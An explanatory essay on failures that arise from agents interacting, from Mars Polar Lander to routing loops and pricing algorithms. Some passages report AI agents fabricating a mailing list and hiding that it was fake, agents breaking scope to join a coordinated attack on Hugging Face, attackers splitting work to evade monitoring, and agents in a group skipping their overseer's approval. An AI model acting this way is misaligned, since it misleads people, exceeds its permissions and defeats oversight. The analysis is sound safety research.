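# Failures that arise from the interaction of AI agents and not from a faulty component

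## What is a failure without a faulty component?

Systems of several AI agents sometimes fail even though every agent did what its designers asked. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, gives an invented example. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights in a hotel, and the chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking program. The summary leaves out the departure airport and the class of seat, so the booking program fills them in with assumptions that usually hold for staff who travel. The contractor ends up with a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

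Both programs are *agents*, which are programs that observe their surroundings and act on them towards a goal. Agents range from a fixed rule that resets a price every night to a language model with access to tools. Reid and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for language models that run in a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. A *component* is any separately specified part of a system, such as an agent, a tool or a software module. Its *specification* states what it must do and what it may assume about its inputs. The booking program is not at fault for assuming a departure from head office if its specification allows that assumption. If the specification instead requires it to ask about missing details, making the assumption is a *component fault*, which is a departure of one component from its own specification.

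A *coupling* is any link through which one agent's behaviour changes another's. In the travel case the link is a text message. It can also be a shared folder or a market price, as when two booksellers' pricing programs each set their price from the other's and push both prices up. Some couplings are stronger than others. The sociologist Charles Perrow, writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, called a system tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects many others, and loosely coupled if it has enough slack to absorb the change. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives air traffic control as an example of a system deliberately designed to be loosely coupled. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller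 has time to correct a mistake.

Investigators work from a *trace*, the recorded sequence of messages and actions in one run of a system. A trace of the travel booking would contain a request, a summary and a purchase, with no error in any of them.

An *interaction failure*, then, is a system failure in which no component departed from its own specification. A run counts as one if it passes a test with three parts:

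1. The system missed its goal.
2. Each agent met its own specification.
3. The same agents would have done acceptably in another arrangement.

The first part assumes that the whole system has a goal that somebody could state without mentioning its components. The second assumes that the components have specifications. Where nobody wrote any, the question of whether a component is faulty has no answer. The third excludes systems that lack something they need. For example, four agents that cannot read German will fail to summarise a German contract however you connect them, even if each meets its specification.

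The travel booking passes on the third part because Reid and colleagues work through the same request again with a structured form instead of free text. This time the booking program finds the fields for departure airport and cabin class empty, stops, and has the chatbot ask the contractor. The program could therefore handle missing information all along, but it never received an empty field when the request was in free text. The first design is bad, as Reid and colleagues grant it may seem, but the defect is in the handoff, which neither agent's specification covered.

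### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

The idea is older than language models. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson drew a similar distinction for engineered systems in general. A *component failure accident* happens when parts stop doing their job, including when one breakdown causes the next. A *component interaction accident* results from the interaction of parts that all satisfy their requirements. The parts may be mechanical or digital components, people or organisations.

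The idea of a failure without a faulty component depends on a strict definition of failure. A component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as set by its requirements, so a component that satisfies bad requirements has not failed. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would say that the brakes failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

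Leveson's main example is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost contact with on its arrival at Mars on 3 December 1999. Its legs carried sensors to detect the ground, and its onboard software was meant to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. Unfolding the legs during the descent produced spurious signals. This noise was normal and expected, in Leveson's account, but the software engineers were working from information that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed. The software therefore shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs and the software both performed as their requirements specified, but the system's designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

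A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, reconstructed the sequence in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The software read each leg's sensor a hundred times a second, and two positive readings in a row set a marker for touchdown. It began reading well before the landing to keep the load on the processor constant, but it could act on the marker only after the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres. At that point it also checked the sensors and ignored any that already showed contact. The legs had been still for about a minute by then, so the sensors passed the check. But no code had cleared the marker, so the software shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the surface at about 20 metres per second.

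This explanation of the textbook interaction accident is inferred, because the spacecraft sent no data during its descent. The board had to rely on ground tests. In two of them, which used the legs of the next lander, at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to stop the engines. JPL concluded that there was "little doubt" about the probable cause but that it could not rule out others. A second review, the *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* report carried by SpaceNews, lists several alternatives, including a loss of control from shifting fuel, a landing site beyond the lander's capabilities, and a parachute that settled over the craft.

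If the board was right, the loss passes the first and third parts of the test. The lander missed its goal, and the same legs and code would have produced a normal landing if the software had started reading the sensors only at 40 metres, when the shaking was over. The second part is harder to judge. A requirement for the whole system said that use of the sensor data must not begin until the lander was close to the ground, but the engineers left that sentence out when they translated the system's requirements into the software's specification. The software met its specification, so Leveson can rightly say that it performed correctly, but it violated the system requirement, so JPL can also rightly say that it "did not behave in the manner intended".

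Leveson's conclusion holds under the definitions above, but only because they define a component's fault relative to its own specification. Anyone who believes that a thorough enough search will always find a fault will point to the missing sentence as the fault.

The second part of the test can also be stricter than Leveson's own usage. *Engineering a Safer World* includes the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge, which killed 193 people. Leveson writes that the people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the schedule and the loading each acted "reliably" on the information they had, but did not see how their decisions would combine. That fairly explains why the ship was so vulnerable, but the ferry also sailed with its bow doors open because the crew member who normally closed them was asleep in his cabin. A component departed from its specification,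 so the ferry is at best a mixed case.

Perrow's "system accidents" are easy to confuse with Leveson's category, but they start with independent failures, which then combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Dulac and colleagues add in a footnote that parts in working order can interact unsafely too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), which applies Leveson's method of hazard analysis to AI tools, credits her with the insight that *most* accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control among parts working "as designed". The passages of her book that draw the distinction say only that accidents often happen this way and that such accidents are becoming more common.

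### When no decisive step exists

After a failed run, somebody usually wants to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why it may not be possible to tell. First, the record may be incomplete, typically because each agent holds only its own part of the history and no single log covers all of it. Second, the record may be complete, but the decisive step, the one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, is hard to identify. Third, there may be no decisive step, because many actions, each reasonable on its own, combined to produce the harm. They call this *diffuse causation* and argue that the outcome can then be attributed only to the participating agents together.

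The remedy for incomplete records is fairly clear. Reid and colleagues recommend logging every action and handoff and giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, because copies of the same design otherwise look alike in the log. They also class the hard-to-find step as a record-keeping problem, which seems too hopeful. By their own description, the record in such a case is already complete, and the investigator lacks a way to read it.

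When a failure has diffuse causes, better logs can at most show that no single step caused it. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations decide beforehand which role or system owner is accountable for an outcome, so that accountability does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. This is sensible management, but it does not explain the failure, and it works best inside one organisation. Reid and colleagues note that when agents belong to many owners, there may be no decisive contributor from whom an injured party could seek redress.

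Diffuse causation is easiest to see in shared-understanding drift. Agents that work in a common environment keep adapting to each other's vocabulary and conventions. Over many exchanges, their working interpretation of a task can move away from what the person who set it meant, even while each agent reasons validly from the information it has. The drift doesn't start from an initial error or a group decision.

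Some interaction failures are not diffuse in this sense. In the travel booking, the booking program could have asked where the contractor was flying from, and that one obvious change would have prevented the failure. Whether not asking was an *error* again depends on the specification.

### Two cases on the other side of the line

A *cascade* is a failure in which one component's error spreads through others. Unlike an interaction failure, it starts with a fault. The two can look the same from the outside because most of the damage in a cascade comes from agents that were only responding to the inputs they received.

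Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which the non-profit project AI Digest gives language models from several companies their own computers, persistent memories and a shared group chat. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list of 93 entries, and did not report that the list didn't exist. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four spent four days looking for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist, and another Claude model tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. Each agent had wasted more than eight hours before a person ended the search.

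The arrangement clearly mattered. A label showing who had made the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real export, and Reid and colleagues list such labels among the measures that might have helped. The belief spread even though the models came from different companies. But the episode fails the second part of the test, because o3 fabricated a list and Claude Sonnet arguably added a fault of its own. Reid and colleagues discuss the case under the heading of drift but describe it as a cascade that then hardened into drift, which is more accurate than either word alone.

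The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved far more agents and rule-breaking. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that it meant to isolate from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of those later took part in the attack. Agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. This conduct violated their specifications under any reading.

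Interaction still made matters worse. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that the group worsened failings the individual agents already had, and cites agents that reasoned they should continue because their peers were doing so. Anderson calls these claims somewhat speculative and gives the main reason for caution, which is that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents on the board may therefore have been the ones most open to persuasion.

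Anderson concludes more broadly that safety often fails to compose, meaning that a group need not have the safe properties of its members. That may well be true of faultless agents too, but this incident is not evidence for it, because these agents were faulty. The part closest to an interaction failure is that they left their messages in an internal store of software packages, which, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, nobody had explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. By working normally, the store connected agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

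## How can correct parts make an incorrect system?

Anderson's claim that safety often fails to compose is part of an older question in computer science about how much you can conclude about a whole system from proofs about each of its parts. Some properties *compose*, meaning that the whole system has them if every part does. For example, if no agent in a pipeline ever deletes a file, the pipeline never deletes a file. Speed doesn't compose this way. Ten agents that each answer within a second may take ten seconds when they work in a row, and they may never answer if each is waiting for another to finish.

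### Promises that rest on other promises

A part's guarantees are rarely unconditional. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the example of a circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on each input wire. If the voltage on a wire is halfway between the two, the circuit may do anything. A part must therefore meet its guarantee, M, only as long as its assumption about its surroundings, E, holds. Reasoning with specifications of this form is called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. The specification does not force the surroundings to satisfy E. For example, the designer of a keyboard may assume that users never press two keys at once, but the keyboard cannot stop them.

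For a part inside a system, the surroundings include all the other parts. Abadi and Lamport's Composition Principle takes this into account. To conclude that a system delivers M whenever its own surroundings satisfy E, you show three things:

1. Each part delivers its guarantee as long as its own assumption holds.
2. Each part's assumption follows from E and the guarantees of the parts.
3. The guarantees of the parts add up to M.

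This works well for parts that run in sequence. Suppose one program sorts any list of names alphabetically, and the next can find a name in any alphabetical list. The first program always produces the kind of list the second needs, and nothing the second does affects the first.

The principle also applies to the loss of Mars Polar Lander and to the travel booking. The defect in both is a failure of the second condition, because one part assumed something that the other never guaranteed. Engineers could have found the mismatch before anything ran if somebody had written the assumption down.

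But a system can also satisfy all three conditions and still fail.

### Two processes that copy each other

The standard example comes from a later paper, Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995). One process controls a variable c and repeatedly sets it to the current value of a second variable, d. Another process controls d and repeatedly sets it to the current value of c. Both start at 0.

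Suppose the first process guarantees that c will always be 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d will always be 0 if c is always 0. Both processes behave as specified, and each guarantees what the other assumes. The reasoning is circular, but the conclusion that both variables stay at 0 is correct.

The conclusion becomes false if "always 0" is changed to "eventually 1". The first process then guarantees that c will eventually be 1, provided that d eventually is, and the second guarantees the reverse. The same two processes satisfy these guarantees, because each would copy a 1 if the other's variable became 1. The guarantees still match the assumptions, but both variables stay at 0 forever. Neither process violates its guarantee, because the condition attached to it is never met.

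The two promises differ in how a process could break them. If c or d ever stopped being 0, one of them would have to change first. The other would still be 0 at that moment, so the process that made the change would have broken its promise while its assumption was still true. A promise to reach 1 eventually can't be broken at any particular moment, because the process might still keep it later. Abadi and Lamport call violations of this kind "sins of omission".

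Computer scientists call a property like "always 0" a *safety property*, meaning that something bad never happens, and one like "eventually 1" a *liveness property*, meaning that something good eventually happens. (This sense of "safety" is much narrower than the one in "AI safety".) Abadi and Lamport showed that circular reasoning is valid under certain technical conditions, mainly that every assumption is a safety property. The conditions also require each part to keep its guarantee M one step longer than its surroundings keep the assumption E. For every n, if E has held up to step n, then M must hold up to step n + 1. The argument can then proceed one step at a time. If all the guarantees have held up to some step, all the assumptions have too, so all the guarantees hold for one more step, and so on.

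The extra step fixes a weakness in the obvious specification, "E implies M". Abadi and Lamport point out that this form allows a part to break its guarantee M first if its surroundings break the assumption E later.

A part can still guarantee that something good eventually happens, as long as that guarantee doesn't rely on circular dependencies in which parts wait for each other to do something good. Ruling out such a circle requires showing which part acts first.

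Two purchasing agents could easily get stuck waiting for each other if each is instructed to send its signed contract only after the other's signed copy arrives. Both would be following their instructions correctly, but neither would ever send a contract. This is an interaction failure in the strict sense, because either agent would have done fine with a counterpart that sends first.

By 1995, Abadi and Lamport had applied their theorem only to "toy examples", and they wrote that formal reasoning about systems was still rare. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) also showed that several rules of this kind are incomplete, which means that some true properties of a system cannot be proved by those rules alone. Failing to prove a system correct part by part therefore does not show that it is broken.

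### Three networks that cannot agree on a route

The copying processes get stuck, but correct parts can also keep changing forever, as can happen in the internet's routing system. The internet's many separately run networks exchange information about routes through the Border Gateway Protocol. Each operator ranks the available routes as it likes, often with little or no coordination with the others, and may rank a long route above a short one.

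Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, asked when such independent choices stop changing. In their model, every network has a ranked list of permitted routes to one destination. A network can use a route through a neighbour only while the neighbour is using the rest of that route. An assignment of routes is *stable* if every network has the best route available given its neighbours' current routes.

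Take networks 1, 2 and 3, all trying to reach a destination 0. (This is a cut-down version of an example that Griffin and colleagues call Bad Gadget, which has a fourth network.) Each has a direct route to 0. But network 1 would rather go through 2, network 2 would rather go through 3, and network 3 would rather go through 1. They permit no other routes, so network 1 can go through 2 only while 2 is going direct. If they all start on their direct routes and then update one at a time, this can happen:

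| What happens | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All start on their direct routes | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 switches to the route it prefers | through 2 | direct | direct |
| 2 switches to the route it prefers | through 2 | through 3 | direct |
| 1 has lost its route and falls back | direct | through 3 | direct |
| 3 switches to the route it prefers | direct | through 3 | through 1 |
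| 2 has lost its route and falls back | direct | direct | through 1 |
| 1 switches to the route it prefers | through 2 | direct | through 1 |
| 3 has lost its route and falls back | through 2 | direct | direct |

The last row is the same as the second, so the sequence can repeat without end.

No stable assignment exists, so updating in a different order would not help. Each network will keep a direct route only if the next network is not using one, and will keep a route through the next network only if that network is going direct. In a stable assignment, direct and indirect routes would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks. Two networks that each prefer to go through the other can alternate, and they have two stable assignments.

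Griffin and colleagues call the circular pattern of preferences a *dispute wheel*. Each network in a ring ranks following the ring to the next network, and then taking that network's route to the destination, at least as high as taking its own route. They proved that if a set of preferences contains no dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable assignment, the networks always reach it, and this remains true after any links fail.

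The wheel comes from the combination of preferences, not from any single network. If network 3 put its direct route first, the routes would settle, with 3 going direct, 2 going through 3, and 1 going direct. But a change by network 1 or network 2 would work equally well, so there is no reason to call any one of the three preferences the mistake. In an earlier paper, *Policy Disputes in Path-Vector Protocols*, Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong therefore use the word "unsafe" for a collection of policies.

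A shared standard would prevent the circle. Suppose that all three networks ranked routes by the same measure of cost, and write c(1,2) for the cost of the link from 1 to 2. Their preferences would then require

c(1,2) + c(2,0) ≤ c(1,0)
c(2,3) + c(3,0) ≤ c(2,0)
c(3,1) + c(1,0) ≤ c(3,0)

Adding the three lines cancels the costs of the direct routes and leaves c(1,2) + c(2,3) + c(3,1) ≤ 0, which is impossible if every link has a positive cost. Griffin and colleagues proved the general version, so networks whose only preference is for fewer hops are always safe.

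Some sets of preferences contain a dispute wheel and still have a stable assignment, though the networks may oscillate for an arbitrarily long time before they reach it. In another example, the networks are stable until one link fails, after which no stable assignment exists, even though nobody has changed a policy.

Finding these conflicts in advance is hard. Deciding whether a stable assignment exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case, and operators often keep their policies private. Operators can suppress routes that change too often, but Griffin and colleagues note that this only makes the oscillation run in "slow motion" and does not give administrators enough information to find its source. The example proves that such failures are possible, but in 2002 nobody knew whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability researchers had observed on the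 real internet.

Two correct parts can also conflict without any loop. Telephone engineers have long dealt with *feature interaction*, in which features that work separately clash when a customer has both. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives on a busy line. Call forwarding on busy diverts that call to another number. If both are switched on, the exchange has two conflicting rules for the same call. Whichever rule it follows, the other feature appears to have failed, unless that feature's specification assumed that no other feature would act on the call. A priority rule solves the problem, but somebody who knows about both features has to write it.

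### Capabilities that agents reach only together

No general theory of this kind exists for AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether any theoretical results characterise when a multi-agent system is more or less reliable than its components. Other papers from 2026 answer narrower questions.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can jointly reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The construction needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden, and one rule: anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ can obtain f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot use the rule, but two agents that have one each can use it together. For instance, u₁ might be the ability to read customers' records, u₂ the ability to send email outside the company, and f the ability to leak the records.

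The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything you can reach from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each their own closure, so both are safe. Their union is unsafe because its closure, {u₁, u₂, f}, contains the forbidden capability f.

An ordinary graph of capabilities would not show this. Such a graph has an arrow from u to v if having u is enough to get v. Neither u₁ nor u₂ is enough to get f, so no arrow leads to f and it looks unreachable. Every path in the graph starts from a single capability, so anything two agents can reach together, one of them could reach alone, and two agents that are each safe alone will always look safe together. Spera instead uses a *hypergraph*, in which one arrow can start from several capabilities at once. Spera grants that a designer could get the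 same effect by adding a point to the ordinary graph for "u₁ and u₂ together", but the designer would first have to suspect that this pair mattered.

The mathematics is simple and, as Spera acknowledges, not new. Logic programming has rules that behave the same way, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine privileges. The paper also tries to measure how often such joint requirements occur. In 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities together. Runs from two more collections were still pending, and much of the count relies on an automatic rule that annotators checked on a sample. Joint requirements therefore seem common when agents use tools, but the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to anything forbidden.

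To apply the theorem to real agents, someone must list the forbidden outcomes and all the rules for combining capabilities. The model also assumes that agents pool all their capabilities and never lose any. Real agents may have no channel between them, or may never combine their capabilities. The theorem therefore describes what a pair of agents could do, which a security reviewer still needs to know.

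Anderson describes a similar real case. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used its Claude model for cyber-espionage. The group had Claude break the work into harmless-looking subtasks and had other copies of Claude carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the harm they did in combination. Because human attackers arranged this combination deliberately, the case is weaker evidence about agents whose actions combine harmfully by accident.

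### Agents that would each wait for permission

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group of agents can lack this property even when each member has it.

The analysis starts from an existing model of one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. It is unsure how much the human would value the action. The human knows the value but sometimes chooses badly, to a degree set by a number β. If the agent waits, the human will usually block a harmful action but may also block a good one. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as either alternative. If its belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is true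 exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. This range narrows as σ falls, so an agent that is confident enough will act or switch itself off without waiting for the human.

In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the threshold is 0.5, so each agent is corrigible on its own. If the other campaign is off, an agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching.

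With both campaigns in play, the agents expect the following values, with agent 1's expectation first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Suppose both agents are waiting for permission. Agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without it. Agent 2 then does better to launch too, because its expected value is 0.10 if it launches and 0.03 if it waits. Neither then gains by going back to waiting, even though each estimates that it is worse off than if both had waited. This happens because an agent that waits gives the manager the option of running only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

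Agrawal and colleagues also prove that individually corrigible agents are always corrigible as a group if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, the other agent's action adds the same amount to all of an agent's options, so the agent's preference for waiting does not change. They call this result "knife-edge" because even a small departure from addition can break it. For example, suppose that running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would wait if it were alone. Once the other agent has launched, the first agent's launch is worth 0.55, which is over the threshold, so it stops asking.

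That description of the theorem is accurate, but it makes the danger sound more general than it is. With the same bonus, an agent that expects 0.1 would still wait. In both worked examples, the agents were already close to the threshold, and in the advertising example a lone agent does only 0.01 better by waiting than by launching. However, Agrawal and colleagues report that the failure also appears under many other ways of combining the two values.

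Communication might help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations' cyber-defence agents in a crisis. Each agent gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, and in either case neither would do better by changing course alone. The outcome depends on what each agent expects the other to do, so a credible signal to wait could be enough to get both to wait. Such a signal would not be enough for the advertising agents, because agent 1 would gain by launching even if it knew that agent 2 would wait.

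The model assumes that there is a single overseer and that the agents choose simultaneously, without communicating. It also assumes that they calculate expected values from explicit beliefs and know one another's beliefs. Language models probably don't fit these assumptions well. A language model that asks for approval probably does so because its developers trained or instructed it to. That habit might persist when other agents are present, or it might fail for different reasons. Still, testing an agent alone does not establish how it will treat its overseer in a group.

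Whether the advertising agents are faulty depends again on the specification. Both complied if they were told to ask for approval whenever that seemed best for the firm, but neither did if they were told always to ask.

### Pipelines whose agents fail together

A more practical approach is to measure the whole system. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each agent a contract that lists what must be true when the agent starts, rules it must never break, and rules it may break briefly if it recovers. This adapts assume-guarantee reasoning to agents that act on prompts and do not always behave the same way twice, so an agent satisfies its contract with a certain probability.

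The usual way to calculate a pipeline's reliability is to multiply the reliabilities of its agents, but this is correct only if the agents fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 18,000 tasks in which one agent hands work to another, using fixed rules instead of a language model to score the results. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures, but choosing one from another company did not significantly reduce it further.

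Suppose two copies of an agent each fail on 10% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of tasks. If instead both fail on 90% of the tasks where at least one fails, both fail on about 9.5% of all tasks, so the second copy is almost useless as a backup. The same dependence helps in a pipeline where both must succeed, because they do so on about 89% of tasks, compared with 81% if their failures were independent.

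Without the independence assumption, four agents that are each 75% reliable have a guaranteed joint reliability of zero, because in the worst case their failures never overlap and each agent spoils a different quarter of the tasks. Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence can be worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the model has the wrong form, more data can narrow the estimate around the wrong number.

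Their own method measures how often the agents succeed and fail together. It considers every pattern of joint failure consistent with those measurements, allowing for sampling error, and reports the lowest reliability among them. With four agents there are 16 combinations of success and failure, and finding the minimum is a routine optimisation problem. In one four-stage pipeline, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25% to 41%. Although 41% is low, an operator can rely on it if future tasks resemble the measured ones.

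However, the certificate does not cover interaction failures in the strict sense. Its calculation starts from which agents met their contracts, so a run where every agent complied is counted in the best of the 16 combinations, whatever happened to the user. If the contracts for the travel-booking system had allowed the booking program to assume the usual airport, the contractor's wrong ticket would have counted as a success.

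## How do pricing algorithms drive each other's prices up?

In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon fell into a loop much like the one among the three networks, except that their prices rose every round instead of returning to where they had been. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes how a researcher in his lab went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91.

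Both prices had gone up by the next day, so Eisen kept watching. He tracked them from 8 to 18 April, according to a CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Eisen could only guess why the two sellers priced the book this way. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted it to be the cheapest by a small margin. Bordeebook had far more positive feedback from buyers, and Eisen suspected it had no copy. It would then have to buy one elsewhere to fill an order, so it charged enough to cover that cost and make a profit.

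Each rule works well against a seller whose price is fixed. If a rival charges $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and bordeebook's gives $127.06. But these two sellers formed a *feedback loop*, a chain of couplings that returns an agent's output to it as input. If bordeebook charges p, profnath will charge 0.9983p, and bordeebook will then charge 1.270589 × 0.9983p, or about 1.268p. This factor of 1.268 is the *loop gain*, the amount by which one trip around the loop multiplies a change.

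After n rounds, bordeebook's price is 1.268ⁿ times its starting price. Starting from $100, it reaches about $23.4 million after 52 rounds, which is less than two months at one round a day. Starting from the first prices Eisen saw, it reaches $23.7 million after ten rounds. The actual listing peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, as its rule required.

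Neither seller's rule contains the number 1.268, and neither seller could have calculated it without knowing the other's rule. Eisen notes that the programs had no sanity check on their prices. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral, but the lack of one is a component fault only if the specification called for it.

Prices keep rising whenever the loop gain is above 1. Below 1, each round of repricing changes the prices by less than the last, so they settle. Two sellers who both undercut by 0.17% have a loop gain of 0.9966, and their prices fall until one of them reaches a floor, such as what the book cost. Prices can also settle at an unreasonable level. If bordeebook had added a fixed $27 to profnath's price, instead of about 27%, the loop gain would have been 0.9983, and bordeebook's price would have risen slowly towards 27/(1 − 0.9983), or about $15,900.

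### Where learning algorithms settle

Many pricing programs try out prices, record the profits, and move towards the prices that earned the most, instead of following a fixed multiplier. Their prices rarely rise without limit, because customers stop buying when prices get too high. But the prices sometimes settle well above the level that competition would produce.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated a market simple enough to work through by hand. Two sellers offer similar products that cost nothing to make. A seller that charges p dollars while its rival charges r dollars sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r units. At two prices that matter here, 40 cents and 80 cents, a seller earns the following profit in each period:

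| | Rival charges 40 cents | Rival charges 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 40 cents** | 14.4 cents | 24.0 cents |
| **Seller charges 80 cents** | 0 cents | 19.2 cents |

Economists call 40 cents the competitive price because, if both sellers charge it, neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. If one company owned both products, it would charge 80 cents for each. Two rivals would also earn more at 80 cents than at 40, but each would then be tempted to undercut the other.

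Suppose the sellers take turns, and each picks the most profitable reply to the other's current price. That reply is (0.48 + 0.6r)/1.8, so when one seller raises its price by 3 cents, the other raises its own by only 1 cent. The loop gain is therefore 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. If one seller starts at 80 cents, the next replies are 53, 44 and 41 cents, approaching 40. If two algorithms stay near 80 cents, there must be another cause, and economists have found several that could explain it.

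### Algorithms that learn to punish price cuts

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimates of how much each price will earn in each situation, counting future profits as well as immediate ones. After every period, the program corrects the estimate for the price it has just charged:

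new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profits. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks a price at random, and does so less often over time. In the main experiment, two sellers chose among 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. Each seller therefore had 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. The programs were given no information about the market or collusion, and they could not communicate.

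Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0 is the profit at competitive prices and 1 is the profit of a monopoly. Across all the learning settings they tried, the programs ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. To find out why neither program undercut the other, they forced one to cut its price for a single period after both had finished learning. The other cut its price in response, and a short price war followed. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price earned less overall than it would have without the cut.

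Two variations support the idea that punishment keeps prices up. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Programs that gave little weight to future profits, with δ at 0.35, scored 0.16, and most of that came from the coarse grid of available prices. Adding competitors weakened the effect without removing it. The score in one typical setting was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

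The experiment's main weakness is how long the programs took to learn. With intermediate settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to stop changing their strategies, which at one price change a minute is more than a year and a half. Few real markets stay the same for that long, although prices began to rise much earlier.

### Algorithms that ignore each other

Calvano and colleagues use the word "collusion" only for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. High prices can also arise between programs that ignore each other. Hansen and colleagues studied sellers that each act as if they had no competitors. The sellers' algorithm, called UCB (upper confidence bound), tracks the average profit from each price, adds a bonus for prices it has seldom tried, and charges the price with the highest total.

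Two identical copies of this algorithm that get similar results tend to run the same experiments at the same time. Each seller therefore rarely observes what happens when it alone raises its price. If the rival's price r always equals the seller's own price p, the seller's sales are 0.48 − 0.3p, so customers seem a third as sensitive to its price as they really are. The most profitable price then appears to be 80 cents, the monopoly price. If the rival's price instead varies independently around 40 cents, sales average 0.72 − 0.9p, and the best price appears to be 40 cents. Hansen and colleagues derive the general form of this bias in a supplement to the paper.

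The simulations, which ran for 2 million periods, support this. When profits were very noisy, the two programs got different results, their experiments diverged, and prices ended near 40 cents. When there was little noise, prices ended near 80 cents, so better data made customers worse off. The two sellers' prices finished within a cent of each other in 3% of simulations of the noisiest market and 69% of simulations of the least noisy one.

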